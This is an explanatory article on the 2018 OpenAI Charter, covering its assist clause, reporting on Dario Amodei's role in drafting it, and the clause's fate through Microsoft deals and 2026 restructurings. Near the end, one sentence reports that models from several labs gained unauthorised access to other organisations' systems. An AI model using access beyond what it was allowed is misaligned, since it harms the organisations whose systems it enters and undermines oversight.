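# Dario Amodei's reported role in drafting the OpenAI Charter (2018)

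## What the OpenAI Charter says

The OpenAI Charter is a statement of principles, fewer than 500 words long, that OpenAI published in April 2018. In its best-known passage, OpenAI promises that if a safety-minded rival comes close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, it will stop competing with that rival and start helping it. Journalists have credited a large part of the document to Dario Amodei, then a senior researcher at OpenAI, who now runs Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors.

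OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit. Its founders, including Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, did not want AGI to come from Google, which owned the leading laboratory, DeepMind. Amodei joined from Google Brain in the summer of 2016. OpenAI's *Team update August* described him as a lead author of the speech recognition system Deep Speech 2 and a main co-author of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a paper on accidents in machine learning systems. At OpenAI he led several teams working on long-term safety and became vice president of research, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's biographical page on him.

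By 2017 OpenAI's leaders had concluded that AGI would take billions of dollars of computing, more than they expected to raise in donations. They and Musk agreed on a for-profit company but then disagreed over who would control it. In a timeline published while Musk was suing it, OpenAI (2024) dates the breakdown to September 2017, when Musk wanted to own a majority of the shares and be chief executive. On 31 January 2018 Musk wrote that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google", and he left in February.

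Sam Altman sent Elon Musk a draft of the Charter on 2 April 2018 and said that OpenAI planned to release it the next week. Musk replied within an hour, "Sounds fine". Both messages are in *OpenAI Email Archives*, a compilation drawn mostly from the court record. On 18 April, Jack Clark, OpenAI's strategy and communications director, testified before a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives. *Written Testimony of Jack Clark* (Clark, 2018) describes the Charter as recently published and includes its principles in full. Their wording matches the version on OpenAI's website in 2026.

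### The mission and the definition of AGI

OpenAI opens the Charter's principles with its mission, to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Systems can meet this definition whether or not they think or understand as people do.

The draft that Altman sent Musk used the phrase "economically-valuable creative work". Without the word "creative", the comparison seems to include work in warehouses and kitchens as well as writing and research, so systems that excelled at desk work but could not do manual work might fall short, though this is unclear. OpenAI did not specify how to count "most" (jobs, hours and wages would all give different answers), how to test whether a system qualified, or who would decide that it had.

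An earlier web page, from when OpenAI had 60 full-time staff, gave its mission as "to build safe AGI" and to spread the benefits widely. The Charter says OpenAI will still try to build AGI directly, but will also consider its mission fulfilled if its work "aids others to achieve this outcome". Under the earlier mission, helping a rival build AGI first would have meant giving up half of OpenAI's purpose. Brockman said in a 2019 interview that "our goal isn't to be the ones to build it". The remark appears in Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* (2025), in which legal scholars, former OpenAI employees and others opposed a restructuring of the company.

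### The four headings

The Charter groups its principles under four headings. Under "Broadly distributed benefits", OpenAI commits to use any influence it gains over AGI's deployment for the benefit of all, and to avoid enabling uses that harm humanity or "unduly concentrate power". Sutskever and Brockman had raised the worry about concentrated power in September 2017, when they told Musk that his terms could leave him with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI" and that OpenAI's goal was to avoid "an AGI dictatorship". The word "unduly" implies that some concentration is acceptable, but OpenAI did not say how much. It is also unclear whether the promise covers power that OpenAI itself gains, or only power that others gain through its technology.

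The same heading contains the sentence "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". A fiduciary is someone legally required to act in another's interest, such as a trustee. Brockman had used almost the same words in his reply to Musk on 31 January 2018, when he wrote that OpenAI should "try our best to remain a non-profit" because its fiduciary duty should be to humanity. The Charter includes the duty but no promise to try to remain a non-profit. Instead, OpenAI wrote that it expected to need "substantial resources" and would act to minimise conflicts of interest among employees and stakeholders. A week before Altman sent the draft, Musk's associate Shivon Zilis had reported to Musk that Altman was already working on an investment for large companies, with returns capped at fifty times the money put in.

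Humanity cannot sue, but under Delaware law the state's Attorney General represents the beneficiaries of a nonprofit, which in OpenAI's case means "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). That protection comes from OpenAI's legal form and does not depend on the Charter.

Under "Long-term safety," OpenAI promised to do the research needed to make AGI safe and to push other developers to adopt it. It did not set aside a share of staff or budget for this research, or promise to hold a system back until the research was done. The assist clause comes next under the same heading. Under "Technical leadership," OpenAI committed to staying at the front of the field and, before AGI arrives, to leading in the areas that suit its mission and expertise.

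Under the last heading, "Cooperative orientation", OpenAI says it will work with other research and policy institutions and provide "public goods", which in 2018 included publishing most of its research. It expected safety and security concerns to "reduce our traditional publishing in the future", while sharing safety, policy and standards research would matter more. Two years earlier, it had told the US tax authority that regularly sharing research with the public was "central to the mission", according to ABC News' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*. But Sutskever was already privately predicting less openness in 2016. Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024) quotes him as saying that as AI came closer, "it will make sense to start being less open". There was also a competitive argument for secrecy.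 In January 2018 Andrej Karpathy, then working on AI at Tesla, warned Musk that open research helped Google "for free", and Musk forwarded the message to Sutskever and Brockman. The Charter gives only the safety and security reason. It contains no rule for deciding what to withhold, so an outsider would have trouble telling whether OpenAI withheld a given piece of research for safety and security or for competitive advantage.

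### The assist clause

The OpenAI Charter expresses concern that late-stage AGI development could become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, OpenAI promises to "stop competing with and start assisting this project". OpenAI would settle the details in "case-by-case agreements", but the Charter says a "typical triggering condition might be" that the project is more likely than not to succeed within two years.

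OpenAI made a firm promise by writing "we commit", but attached loose conditions to it. For example, OpenAI did not specify whose values a "value-aligned" project must share, though presumably it meant those of its mission. It also appointed no outside judge, so by default OpenAI decides whether a competitor qualifies, even though it would have to stop competing if one did. A laboratory acting in good faith could still judge its competitors to be a little careless.

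Estimating the rival's chances is difficult for the same reason, and also because the rival has the best evidence. OpenAI would have to ask the rival or infer its chances from published results. "Success" could also mean either that the rival builds AGI or that it builds AGI safely. A reckless project could have a high chance of building AGI but a low chance of doing so safely, though it should already have failed the "safety-conscious" condition.

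"Assisting" could require a great deal or very little. In a draft announcement of March 2019, OpenAI described itself as "willing to merge with a value-aligned organization", even if its investors got nothing. Not For Private Gain's letter raised the possibility of OpenAI offering computing power, staff and intellectual property to another American company or to the US government. Lending a few safety researchers would arguably count as assisting too. "Stop competing" is harder to satisfy with so little, but OpenAI left open whether it would have to withdraw its products or only stop training more capable systems. Case-by-case agreements also need the rival's consent, and the rival might not want the help. Eight years after the Charter, Not For Private Gain's *Update* (2026) called on OpenAI to confirm that it still held to the commitment and to describe its preparations for carrying it out.

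The Charter qualifies its two-year, better-than-even figure with "typical" and "might", which makes it an example of a trigger rather than a fixed threshold. OpenAI could step aside at a lower figure, or hold out for a higher one, without contradicting the sentence. The example still gives a rough scale of about even odds within about two years. If OpenAI said it would yield only to a rival about to switch on AGI, that would be far from what it called typical in 2018.

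### A hypothetical case

Suppose OpenAI estimates that a competing laboratory has a 30% chance of building AGI within two years (the numbers here are invented). That is below one half, so it does not meet the example condition, and OpenAI can keep competing. Six months later, after strong results from the competitor, OpenAI raises its estimate to 55%.

| Condition | At 30% | At 55% |
|---|---|---|
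| Better-than-even chance within two years | Not met | Met |
| Rival is value-aligned | Not established | Not established |
| Rival is safety-conscious | Not established | Not established |
| Rival is ahead of OpenAI | Not established | Not established |
| The two sides have agreed terms | Not met | Not met |

Only the first row has changed. The two judgements of character remain to be made, and nobody has negotiated what assistance would consist of.

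The fourth row matters because a rival can have a better-than-even chance of success and still be less likely than OpenAI to be first. Suppose OpenAI puts its own chance over the same two years at 60%, against the rival's 55%. Assume that the two efforts are independent and that, if both succeed, each is equally likely to have been first. OpenAI then wins with probability 0.60 × 0.45 + ½ × 0.60 × 0.55 = 0.435, and the rival wins with probability 0.55 × 0.40 + ½ × 0.60 × 0.55 = 0.385. The remaining 0.18 is the probability that neither succeeds. On the natural reading of "before we do", OpenAI would have no obligation to the rival yet, and the two laboratories would continue the kind of close race that worried OpenAI.

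It is also doubtful that anyone can forecast AGI well enough to tell a 45% chance from a 55% chance, and in this example that difference determines whether the first condition holds.

### Yielding and leading

OpenAI promised under one heading to yield, and insisted under the next that it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities". It said it could not otherwise deal effectively with AGI's impact on society, because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". As the signatories of the 2025 letter explain the reasoning, no one is better placed to make sure that AGI is safe than the organisation building it, and an academic safety laboratory would have no direct influence over the most advanced systems.

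The two commitments can be reconciled if OpenAI's purpose in keeping up with the leading laboratory is to make its help useful. A laboratory years behind would have little to offer the leader and would be a poor judge of how close the leader was to AGI.

In practice, the Charter's aim of leading in AI conflicts with its assist clause, under which OpenAI would stop competing with a rival and help it. Another strong competitor intensifies the race, which is the danger the clause is supposed to reduce. Staying at the front also takes capital, and investors stand to lose if OpenAI stops. The more successfully OpenAI leads, the less often a rival will be ahead of it. In July 2017 Sutskever had listed what OpenAI needed to do, including "have the best AI results each year" and secure "an overwhelming hardware advantage". A laboratory that managed all of that would probably never have to yield to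 anyone. The Charter has no rule for ranking its headings. The mission statement above them favours yielding, since it counts a rival's success with OpenAI's help as OpenAI's own, but it leaves the people competing to decide when to yield.

### The Charter and the certificate of incorporation

The OpenAI Charter is separate from the company's certificate of incorporation, the legal document that creates a corporation and states its purpose, which lawyers often also call a "charter". OpenAI's certificate dates from 8 December 2015, and a copy is attached to the *Initial Registration Form* (2017) that OpenAI filed with California's charity regulator. Its stated purpose is to fund the research, development and distribution of AI technology. The corporation "will seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable", and it is "not organized for the private gain of any person".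 The certificate does not mention AGI or assisting a rival. OpenAI added AGI to its legal purpose only in an amendment of April 2020, two years after the Charter.

The certificate has legal force, so a state attorney general can act against directors who depart from the purpose in it. In 2018, Altman described a different kind of enforcement for the Charter, saying "we made this public so the public would hold us accountable".

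The Charter later gained some legal weight. When OpenAI created a company with capped investor returns in 2019, investors and employees signed agreements putting the company's obligation to the Charter first. In October 2025, as OpenAI restructured again, the Attorneys General of Delaware and California secured commitments that the new company would use the Charter's principles and publish them. But Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) points out that the assist clause would legally bind the new company only if it were in the company's certificate, and it is not. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) uses "charter" for both documents, with "OpenAI Charter" meaning the 2018 principles and "Delaware charter" meaning the new company's certificate.

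Coverage of the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI can cause the same confusion between the 2015 certificate and the 2018 Charter. Musk testified that he had donated on the strength of OpenAI's founding mission and a review of its "corporate charter", according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Says No Contract Dictating His Early Donation to OpenAI* (2026). He must have meant the certificate, because the Charter did not exist when he made his early donations. Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* (2026) reports his lawyer's argument that OpenAI had failed to open-source its technology or prioritise safety, as its "founding charter" required. The open-source wording is in the certificate, qualified by "when applicable", but the certificate does not mention safety. The Charter does mention safety, but on openness it forecasts that OpenAI will publish less.

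## What the reporting says about who wrote it

OpenAI published the Charter without an author's name. In a short preamble, it credited two years of work on its strategy, as well as feedback from "many people" inside and outside the organisation. Amodei joined in the summer of 2016, so he was there for most of that period.

The preamble is consistent with one person having written every sentence and then asked colleagues for comments, or with a committee having argued over each line. Organisations usually issue statements of principle in their own name, so the lack of a byline is little evidence against a main author.

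Brockman said on a podcast in 2019 that OpenAI had spent about a year "really compiling" the Charter, and that getting people to agree on a single document "wasn't trivial". He also recalled employees objecting during the work that something was heading in the wrong direction. He said "we" when he described the work and credited no individual. If it did take about a year, it began around the spring of 2017, well before Musk left.

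The draft that Altman sent Musk on 2 April 2018, reproduced in *OpenAI Email Archives*, is the earliest public version of the text. It already contains the assist clause in almost exactly its published wording. Altman did not say who had written the draft.

### Amodei's share and Brockman's

Brockman became the Charter's most visible advocate. Karen Hao, a technology journalist, profiled OpenAI for MIT Technology Review in early 2020, and TNW (2020) quoted her description of Brockman reciting the Charter "like scripture". OpenAI also tied employees' pay to how well they followed the Charter. None of this means that Brockman wrote it.

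In a March 2026 history of the rift between OpenAI and Anthropic, Keach Hagey and Berber Jin of the Wall Street Journal report that Amodei was annoyed at Brockman for going on a podcast to discuss subjects such as the Charter "despite having contributed less to it than Amodei did". The Greek newspaper To Vima republished the article. Hagey and Jin do not identify the podcast, though the 2019 interview would fit. They write "charter" in lower case, but they are very unlikely to mean the certificate of incorporation, which dates from before Amodei arrived.

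This is the most direct published statement about authorship, but it is ambiguous. Hagey and Jin may be reporting as fact that Amodei contributed more, or they may be reporting his own view that he did, to explain why he was annoyed.

The article offers some evidence for each reading. Elsewhere in it, Hagey and Jin mark Amodei's opinions as his own: he "considered" a round of layoffs needlessly cruel, and he "felt" that two of Altman's promises conflicted. They use no such word for the comparison with Brockman, which suggests that they accepted it. But the comparison appears in a passage about Amodei feeling that he did not get enough credit, and the next paragraph begins "One such slight". To establish the comparison independently, the reporters would have needed evidence of what both men did, and they cite no draft, email or named witness. It reads more like Amodei's grievance, which the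 reporters saw no reason to doubt, than a separate finding.

Even if Amodei contributed more to the Charter than Brockman, he may not have been its main author in any ordinary sense. For example, Amodei could have been responsible for 20% of it, Brockman for 10%, and a dozen colleagues for the rest (the numbers are invented). Someone else, such as Altman or Sutskever, could also have done more than either of them.

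Hagey and Jin based their account on interviews with current and former employees of both companies and with people close to the leaders. The interviewees were recalling events from about eight years earlier, and many of them favored one side. Amodei has built Anthropic's brand on the idea that it is safer than OpenAI, and credit for OpenAI's most self-denying promise would support that brand. People loyal to Brockman have an incentive to play down Amodei's role. The article includes no reply from Brockman on this point, so it is unclear whether he would dispute it.

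Hao's book *Empire of AI* (2025) draws on a larger body of interviews. Justin Hendrix wrote in *Decolonizing the Future* that it was based on 300 interviews with around 260 people, along with correspondence and documents. The interviewees included 90 current and former OpenAI executives, and 40 current and former executives and employees of other companies, including Anthropic. OpenAI did not cooperate with the book, although Hao had earlier been one of the few journalists to get inside the company, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI’s Secrets are Revealed in Empire of AI*.

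In *Gods and Demons* (2025), the tenth chapter of her book, Hao describes Amodei's alarm at Altman's conduct, including a lack of openness about OpenAI's deal with Microsoft. She does not say there who wrote the Charter, though her many interviews put her in a good position to find out. Anyone citing Hao for Amodei's authorship would need to find the claim elsewhere in her work.

### Amodei's notes and the assist clause

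The other main piece of reporting is Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz's 18,000-word investigation of Altman, which the New Yorker published in April 2026. Their sources included more than 200 pages of notes that Amodei took while at OpenAI. Two accounts of the investigation discuss the notes and the Charter. Tech Brew, a business newsletter, summarised the article, and the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quoted long passages from it in *OpenAI #16*.

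According to Tech Brew, the notes show that Amodei "advocated for" the assist clause, which insiders called "merge and assist". This claim is narrower than the Journal's because it concerns a single clause, not the whole document. It also describes arguing for the clause, which is different from writing it. Amodei may have supported a clause that one colleague thought of and another drafted. It would not be surprising if he came up with it himself, but Tech Brew does not say that he did.

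The timing of his advocacy also matters. If Amodei was pressing for the clause in 2017 or early 2018, he was helping to decide what went into the Charter, but if the notes only record him defending it later, they are evidence of how much he cared about an existing promise. Tech Brew gives no date and moves directly to 2019, when OpenAI was negotiating an investment from Microsoft. In the passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands at that time, with "preservation" of the clause first. The clause already existed by then, and Amodei would have had good reason to want it preserved whoever had written it.

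Still, the 2019 demand is some evidence that Amodei helped write the clause. He ranked it above all his other safety demands, and people tend to fight hardest for the parts of a document they contributed. It is hard to say how strong this evidence is, since a safety researcher who had only read the Charter carefully might have made the same list.

Amodei took these notes at OpenAI, before he had Anthropic, a competing company, to promote, so they are less exposed to hindsight than interviews given in 2026. But they are one participant's record of his own disputes. In them Amodei wrote that "the problem with OpenAI is Sam himself", and Altman remembers some of the later quarrels differently. The notes are probably reliable on what Amodei argued for, but they are weaker evidence of what his colleagues contributed, since he may not have seen it or thought it worth writing down.

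### The adviser's proposal

Amodei hired an adviser on ethics and policy in the autumn of 2017, about six months before the Charter came out. According to Hagey and Jin, the adviser gave OpenAI's leaders a presentation on how the laboratory could coordinate the other AI companies and eventually act as an intermediary between them and the US government. The aim was something like an international regime for advanced AI.

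The adviser was probably Page Hedley. Hagey and Jin don't name the adviser, but The Org's *Page Hedley* lists a past job as policy and ethics adviser at OpenAI, and Farrow and Marantz quote Hedley on what happened next.

Brockman got the idea from the presentation that OpenAI could raise money by selling AGI to governments. When Amodei asked which ones, Brockman said the nuclear powers on the United Nations Security Council, so as not to upset the balance between them. These include Russia and China. Amodei thought the idea was close to treason and considered quitting.

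People inside OpenAI came to call the idea the "countries plan". In the New Yorker passages that Mowshowitz reproduces, Jack Clark says Brockman wanted to set up a prisoner's dilemma among nations, in which each would find it dangerous not to fund OpenAI. Executives raised the approach with at least one potential donor, then dropped it after several employees talked about leaving. Brockman says he was not serious, although Farrow and Marantz had documents from the time and accounts from several participants.

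The episode makes it more plausible that Amodei influenced the Charter. He had brought in someone to work on relations between competing laboratories while OpenAI was compiling its principles, according to Brockman's account of the timing. The countries plan would also have given him a reason to want some principles in writing. And he had bargaining power, since in early 2018 he agreed to stay at OpenAI only on conditions about who would lead it.

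But the proposal and the assist clause are less alike than they first appear. The adviser wanted OpenAI to coordinate the other companies, presumably for years, while under the clause OpenAI would stop competing at a late stage and join whoever is ahead. The Charter also doesn't mention governments, which were central to the proposal. The closest match is the Charter's line about creating "a global community" to address AGI's challenges, but it is so vague that almost anyone at OpenAI could have written it.

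The same caution applies to Amodei's public statements, such as his 2017 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. Overlap between his views and the Charter would show that he agreed with it, perhaps early, but not that he drafted it, because many people who worried about AI safety in 2017 worried about races between laboratories.

Matching ideas to people also works poorly for the rest of the Charter. In emails to Musk, Brockman had already raised fiduciary duty, Brockman and Sutskever had raised concentrated power, and Sutskever had raised becoming less open. Amodei held a similar view on openness and pushed for reviews of hazardous information while OpenAI was still encouraging staff to share their research, according to a report by The Information that appears in Chinese in 凤凰网's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026). Resemblance alone would point to Brockman for the sentence about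 fiduciary duty, but to no one clearly for the sentence about publishing less.

These comparisons are biased, though. Most of the emails that have become public are ones that Musk sent or received, and Brockman, Sutskever and Altman wrote to him far more than Amodei did. Their phrases from those years are therefore easy to find, while most of Amodei's are still private.

### How strong the case is

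The claim that Amodei contributed substantially to the Charter is well supported. The Journal reported that he contributed more than Brockman, a co-founder and the Charter's leading public advocate. The New Yorker had notes in which he argued for the Charter's most distinctive promise, and his demands in 2019 are consistent with both reports. The reports may not be fully independent, because Amodei could be the ultimate source of both, through his notes for the New Yorker and through complaints he made to colleagues for the Journal. His contribution is therefore better described as well supported than as documented. Still, it would be odd for him to have complained about credit for the Charter, and to have made one of its clauses his first demand, if he had had little to do with it.

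There is less evidence that Amodei was the charter's main author. This may well be true, and it is consistent with everything above, but the only published comparison is between him and one colleague. Brockman's description of a year of discussion and OpenAI's mention of "many people" are some evidence against it, but not strong evidence, because companies tend to describe their principles as a joint effort.

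The claim that he alone came up with the assist clause has even less support. Tech Brew describes him advocating it, and Mowshowitz's extracts describe him defending it. Neither says he thought of it, and the adviser or anyone else in the 2017 discussions could have suggested it first.

The 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit has not so far settled who wrote the Charter. Tech Emails, an online archive, lists messages involving Altman from the case, from early plans for OpenAI to texts sent in 2023, and none of the headings mentions the drafting of the Charter. This is not very surprising, because the case was about what Musk had been promised when he gave money, and he had left OpenAI by the time it finished the Charter.

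The best evidence would be the drafts from before 2 April 2018, with their comments and revision history. They would show when the assist clause first appeared and who added it. They might also explain why insiders spoke of "merge and assist" when the published clause does not contain the word "merge". The word could be left over from an earlier version.

However, a revision history could understate Amodei's part. 凤凰网 also carries The Information's report that at OpenAI he wrote memos on a computer with no connection to Wi-Fi or outside networks, and gave colleagues printouts instead of using Google Docs. If he proposed the clause that way, the shared file might record only the name of the person who typed it in. Historians would then need the printouts, his notes from 2017 and early 2018, or testimony from participants in the discussions, such as Clark, Hedley and Brockman.

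## What happened to the promise to assist a rival

OpenAI had to reconcile the assist clause with outside investment when it created its capped-profit company in March 2019, less than a year after publishing the Charter. Investors and employees accepted that the Charter came before their own stakes. OpenAI (2019) added that only board members without a stake could vote where investors' interests and the mission might conflict. *What OpenAI told California's Attorney General* quotes the for-profit company's operating agreement, which ranked the Charter's principles above "any obligation to generate a profit". Formally, then, investors had accepted the risk of losing their entire investment if OpenAI helped a rival.

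### The Microsoft investment

While OpenAI was negotiating Microsoft's investment that year, Altman agreed to the first safety demand on Amodei's list, which was to preserve the assist clause. In June, as the deal was closing, Amodei discovered a new provision that let Microsoft block OpenAI from any merger. "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed," he recalled. He confronted Altman, who denied the provision existed. Amodei read it aloud and got another colleague to confirm to Altman that it was there. This account comes from the New Yorker passages that Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces. Altman says he does not remember the confrontation.

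A veto over mergers affects the published clause even though the clause never mentions merging, because only three months earlier OpenAI had interpreted the Charter as a promise to merge. A merger is also the simplest way to stop competing and start assisting at the same time. Two laboratories that stay separate have their own investors and products, and each has some reason to get ahead. If they merged, the leading project would get OpenAI's researchers, computers and unpublished methods without negotiating for each.

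Microsoft would have had the most reason to use its veto just when the clause applied. If a rival was about to build AGI and OpenAI wanted to merge with it for little or nothing, Microsoft would have had to approve the loss of its own investment to honor a promise that only OpenAI had made.

OpenAI could still have helped a rival in other ways, such as by stopping the training of larger models, withdrawing products, lending researchers or sharing its safety work. It could perhaps also have licensed technology to the rival. Brockman told Fortune (2019) that OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation to license any given technology", and that it would refuse a licence that was contrary to the mission. OpenAI could therefore refuse Microsoft a licence, even though it had given Microsoft the right to block mergers. The wording of the merger provision is not public. If it also covered sales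 of major assets, it would have ruled out more kinds of help.

By "eighty per cent", Amodei presumably meant that most of the Charter's value lay in the promise to assist, since the assist clause and the sentence explaining it make up about a sixth of the document's words. The figure still seems high. Microsoft's veto could block a merger, the most complete form of help, but OpenAI could stop competing without one.

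It is also unclear whether Microsoft could have enforced the veto. Microsoft was not among the capped-profit company's first backers, but OpenAI had said that all investors would accept the Charter's priority. If Microsoft signed the same terms, OpenAI could have argued that those terms overrode the veto. Large investors have ordinary reasons to want a say over mergers, so Microsoft may not have had the assist clause in mind.

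This account rests largely on Amodei's notes and recollection. Tech Brew also reports the veto, but its report summarises the same New Yorker article and is not independent confirmation. The provision's existence is the easiest part to establish, because the contract would show whether it was there. What Altman said about it is harder to establish, and failing to remember a conversation is different from denying it.

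### The Charter in employees' pay

The Charter still mattered inside OpenAI after the Microsoft deal. Karen Hao, who spent three days at the company's office for her 2020 profile, called the text "so sacred" that OpenAI tied employees' pay to it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's flagging techno-utopianianism exposes tensions between business and public benefits* (2020). She also found a "misalignment" between what OpenAI said publicly and how it operated privately.

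Linking pay to the Charter gave employees a reason to take it seriously, but probably did little to strengthen the assist clause. A manager can judge whether a researcher shares safety work or cooperates with other institutions, but no employee could show that they were following a promise that applied only if a rival came close to AGI. The leadership would decide whether to yield anyway. By April 2026, according to Tech Brew, insiders were saying that the Charter no longer guided the company's behaviour. It is unclear whether OpenAI still links pay to it.

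### The AGI clause in Microsoft's contract

OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft had a separate term about AGI, usually called the AGI clause. Under this clause, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI, regardless of any rival's progress.

The programmer Willison (2026) traces the term "AGI" through OpenAI's and Microsoft's announcements in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. In July 2019 OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. The Charter's definition of AGI was too loose to settle a contract dispute, and a 2023 agreement used a financial test instead. The Information reported that AGI would count as achieved only when OpenAI's systems could earn the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. A system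 could outperform people at most jobs and still fail that test, for example if competition kept prices low.

Originally, OpenAI could end Microsoft's access by declaring that it had built AGI, as Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* explains. From October 2025, an independent expert panel would have to verify any such declaration. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or until the end of 2030, whichever came first. In February 2026, the companies said that the contract's definition of AGI and the process for verifying it had not changed.

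Microsoft and OpenAI changed their terms on 27 April 2026. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products would run through 2032 and no longer be exclusive. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison and The Verge both took those words to mean that the AGI clause had ended. The companies did not say so directly in the terms Willison quotes, but the clause seems to have no remaining effect.

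The new terms could make the assist clause easier to carry out in one way and harder in another. A non-exclusive licence leaves OpenAI freer to share its technology with a rival. But Microsoft no longer loses its rights when AGI arrives, and a rival might hesitate to pool its work with OpenAI's if Microsoft could end up with a licence to the result.

The AGI clause also shows that a promise about AGI needs specific terms to be usable. With large sums depending on the clause, the companies added a number, a panel and an end date. OpenAI has published no similar terms for the assist clause.

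### The principles of April 2026

The day before the new Microsoft terms, OpenAI published *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) under its chief executive's name. The five principles are democratisation, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. The statement keeps the Charter's mission but omits its promise to stop competing with a rival and assist it.

The closest successor to the assist clause appears under resilience. Altman expects periods when OpenAI will need to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious problems "before proceeding further with our work". This is broader than the assist clause in some ways, since it could apply at any stage, whoever is ahead, and it includes governments, which the Charter does not mention. It also requires much less of OpenAI, which would work with others for a while and then continue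 its own work, whereas under the Charter it would give up its attempt to build AGI first. Altman also wrote "we expect", where the Charter has "we commit".

The first new principle may count against a merger. Altman writes that OpenAI will resist the consolidation of power "in the hands of the few", and prefers a decentralised future to one in which a handful of companies control superintelligence. If two leading laboratories merged, fewer companies would be in control. The Charter also warned against concentrating power, so it had a similar tension, but decentralisation is much more prominent in the new principles.

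*Their principles*, by the writer caput, concluded that the assist promise was "gone" and counted 12 mentions of AGI in the Charter against two in the new statement. The count is right, and the new statement is much longer. But one of the two remaining mentions is in the line about collaborating with other AGI efforts, and omitting the promise from the new statement does not withdraw it from the Charter. Altman did not mention the Charter, but he did promise that OpenAI would be transparent about "when, how, and why our operating principles change", which makes the silence about its best-known principle awkward.

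### The clause's status now

OpenAI has not withdrawn the assist clause. A copy of its Charter page from 24 June 2026, two months after Altman published the new principles, still includes the clause in full. Not For Private Gain (2026) found the clause still on the website in September and wrote that OpenAI had given "little public indication" of how it regarded the obligation.

OpenAI now has two sets of principles. The Charter describes "the principles we use to execute on OpenAI's mission". In its public policy agenda of 3 June, OpenAI (2026) said its work was "guided by five core principles", meaning the April ones. It has not said which set would prevail if they conflict.

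OpenAI's October 2025 agreement with the California Attorney General also gives it a legal reason to keep the Charter online. The San Francisco Superior Court would hear any dispute, and neither side can end the agreement alone. This makes it harder to call the Charter a relic. But the agreement identifies the Charter by its web address, and it is debatable whether that fixes the 2018 wording or lets OpenAI edit the page.

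OpenAI has continued to rely on other parts of the Charter. In a May 2025 letter to California's Attorney General, OpenAI (2025) cited it for the company's mission and for the need to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities". That passage supports raising money and competing, so it suited the company's defense of a new for-profit structure better than the assist clause would have.

### Whether OpenAI must already yield to Anthropic

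Altman wrote in June 2025 that "the takeoff has started", referring to artificial superintelligence. The New Yorker remarked that this was arguably the point at which, under the Charter, OpenAI might stop competing with other companies and start working with them. A stronger argument from 2026 is that the clause already obliges OpenAI to yield to Anthropic in particular. It needs four premises:

1. OpenAI is still bound by the clause.
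2. Anthropic has a better-than-even chance of building AGI within two years.
3. Anthropic is likely to get there before OpenAI.
4. Anthropic is value-aligned and safety-conscious.

The Charter appears on OpenAI's website and in the California agreement, which supports the first premise, at least as far as OpenAI's word goes. The second premise is much more plausible than it would have been in 2018. According to Not For Private Gain, Altman said in 2026 that he expected OpenAI to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of the year. If he was right, a competitor a few months behind would very probably succeed within two years.

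However, the same forecast counts against the third premise. Altman was predicting that OpenAI itself would have AGI, and a competitor that arrives a few months later has not come close "before we do". His remark about takeoff doesn't support the premise either, because he was describing the progress of AI in general, not a rival's lead. There is also no agreed estimate of either laboratory's chances. Google could meet the two-year condition as well. OpenAI would then have to decide which competitor to assist, and the Charter refers only to "this project".

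People also disagree about whether Anthropic is safety-conscious. Its supporters can point to its willingness to accept outside scrutiny, including a commitment on evaluators that Altman said in September 2026 OpenAI would match, as Constantin's *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (2026) reported. Critics can point to failures. Not For Private Gain notes that models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, though it considers OpenAI's incident arguably the most serious. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring" well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). No laboratory qualifies as safety-conscious if the term requires having solved those problems. Anthropic has a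 good case if taking them seriously is enough, but OpenAI could say the same of itself and see no reason to step aside.

There is also no obvious enforcer. The California Attorney General might go to court if OpenAI deleted the Charter, but asking a judge to rule that Anthropic was ahead and deserved OpenAI's help would be a very different case. OpenAI's directors are better placed to act. Under commitments secured by the Delaware Department of Justice, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on safety and security issues. The assist clause comes under "Long-term safety" in the Charter, so a decision to yield arguably qualifies, but OpenAI has not published how it interprets safety and security issues. The nonprofit can replace those directors, but only two of the 11 members of its own board are not also on the company's board, according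 to *OpenAI Report Card*.

Even if OpenAI wanted to keep the promise, doing so might violate antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors not to compete. In September 2026 Amodei called on AI companies to slow down, and wanted a US antitrust waiver so that they could coordinate. OpenAI then disclosed that it had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks, Yildirim (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*. Within days, four consumers had sued those three companies and SpaceXAI over an alleged agreement to slow AI. They based their complaint on the companies' public statements, according to Stan (2026) in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*.

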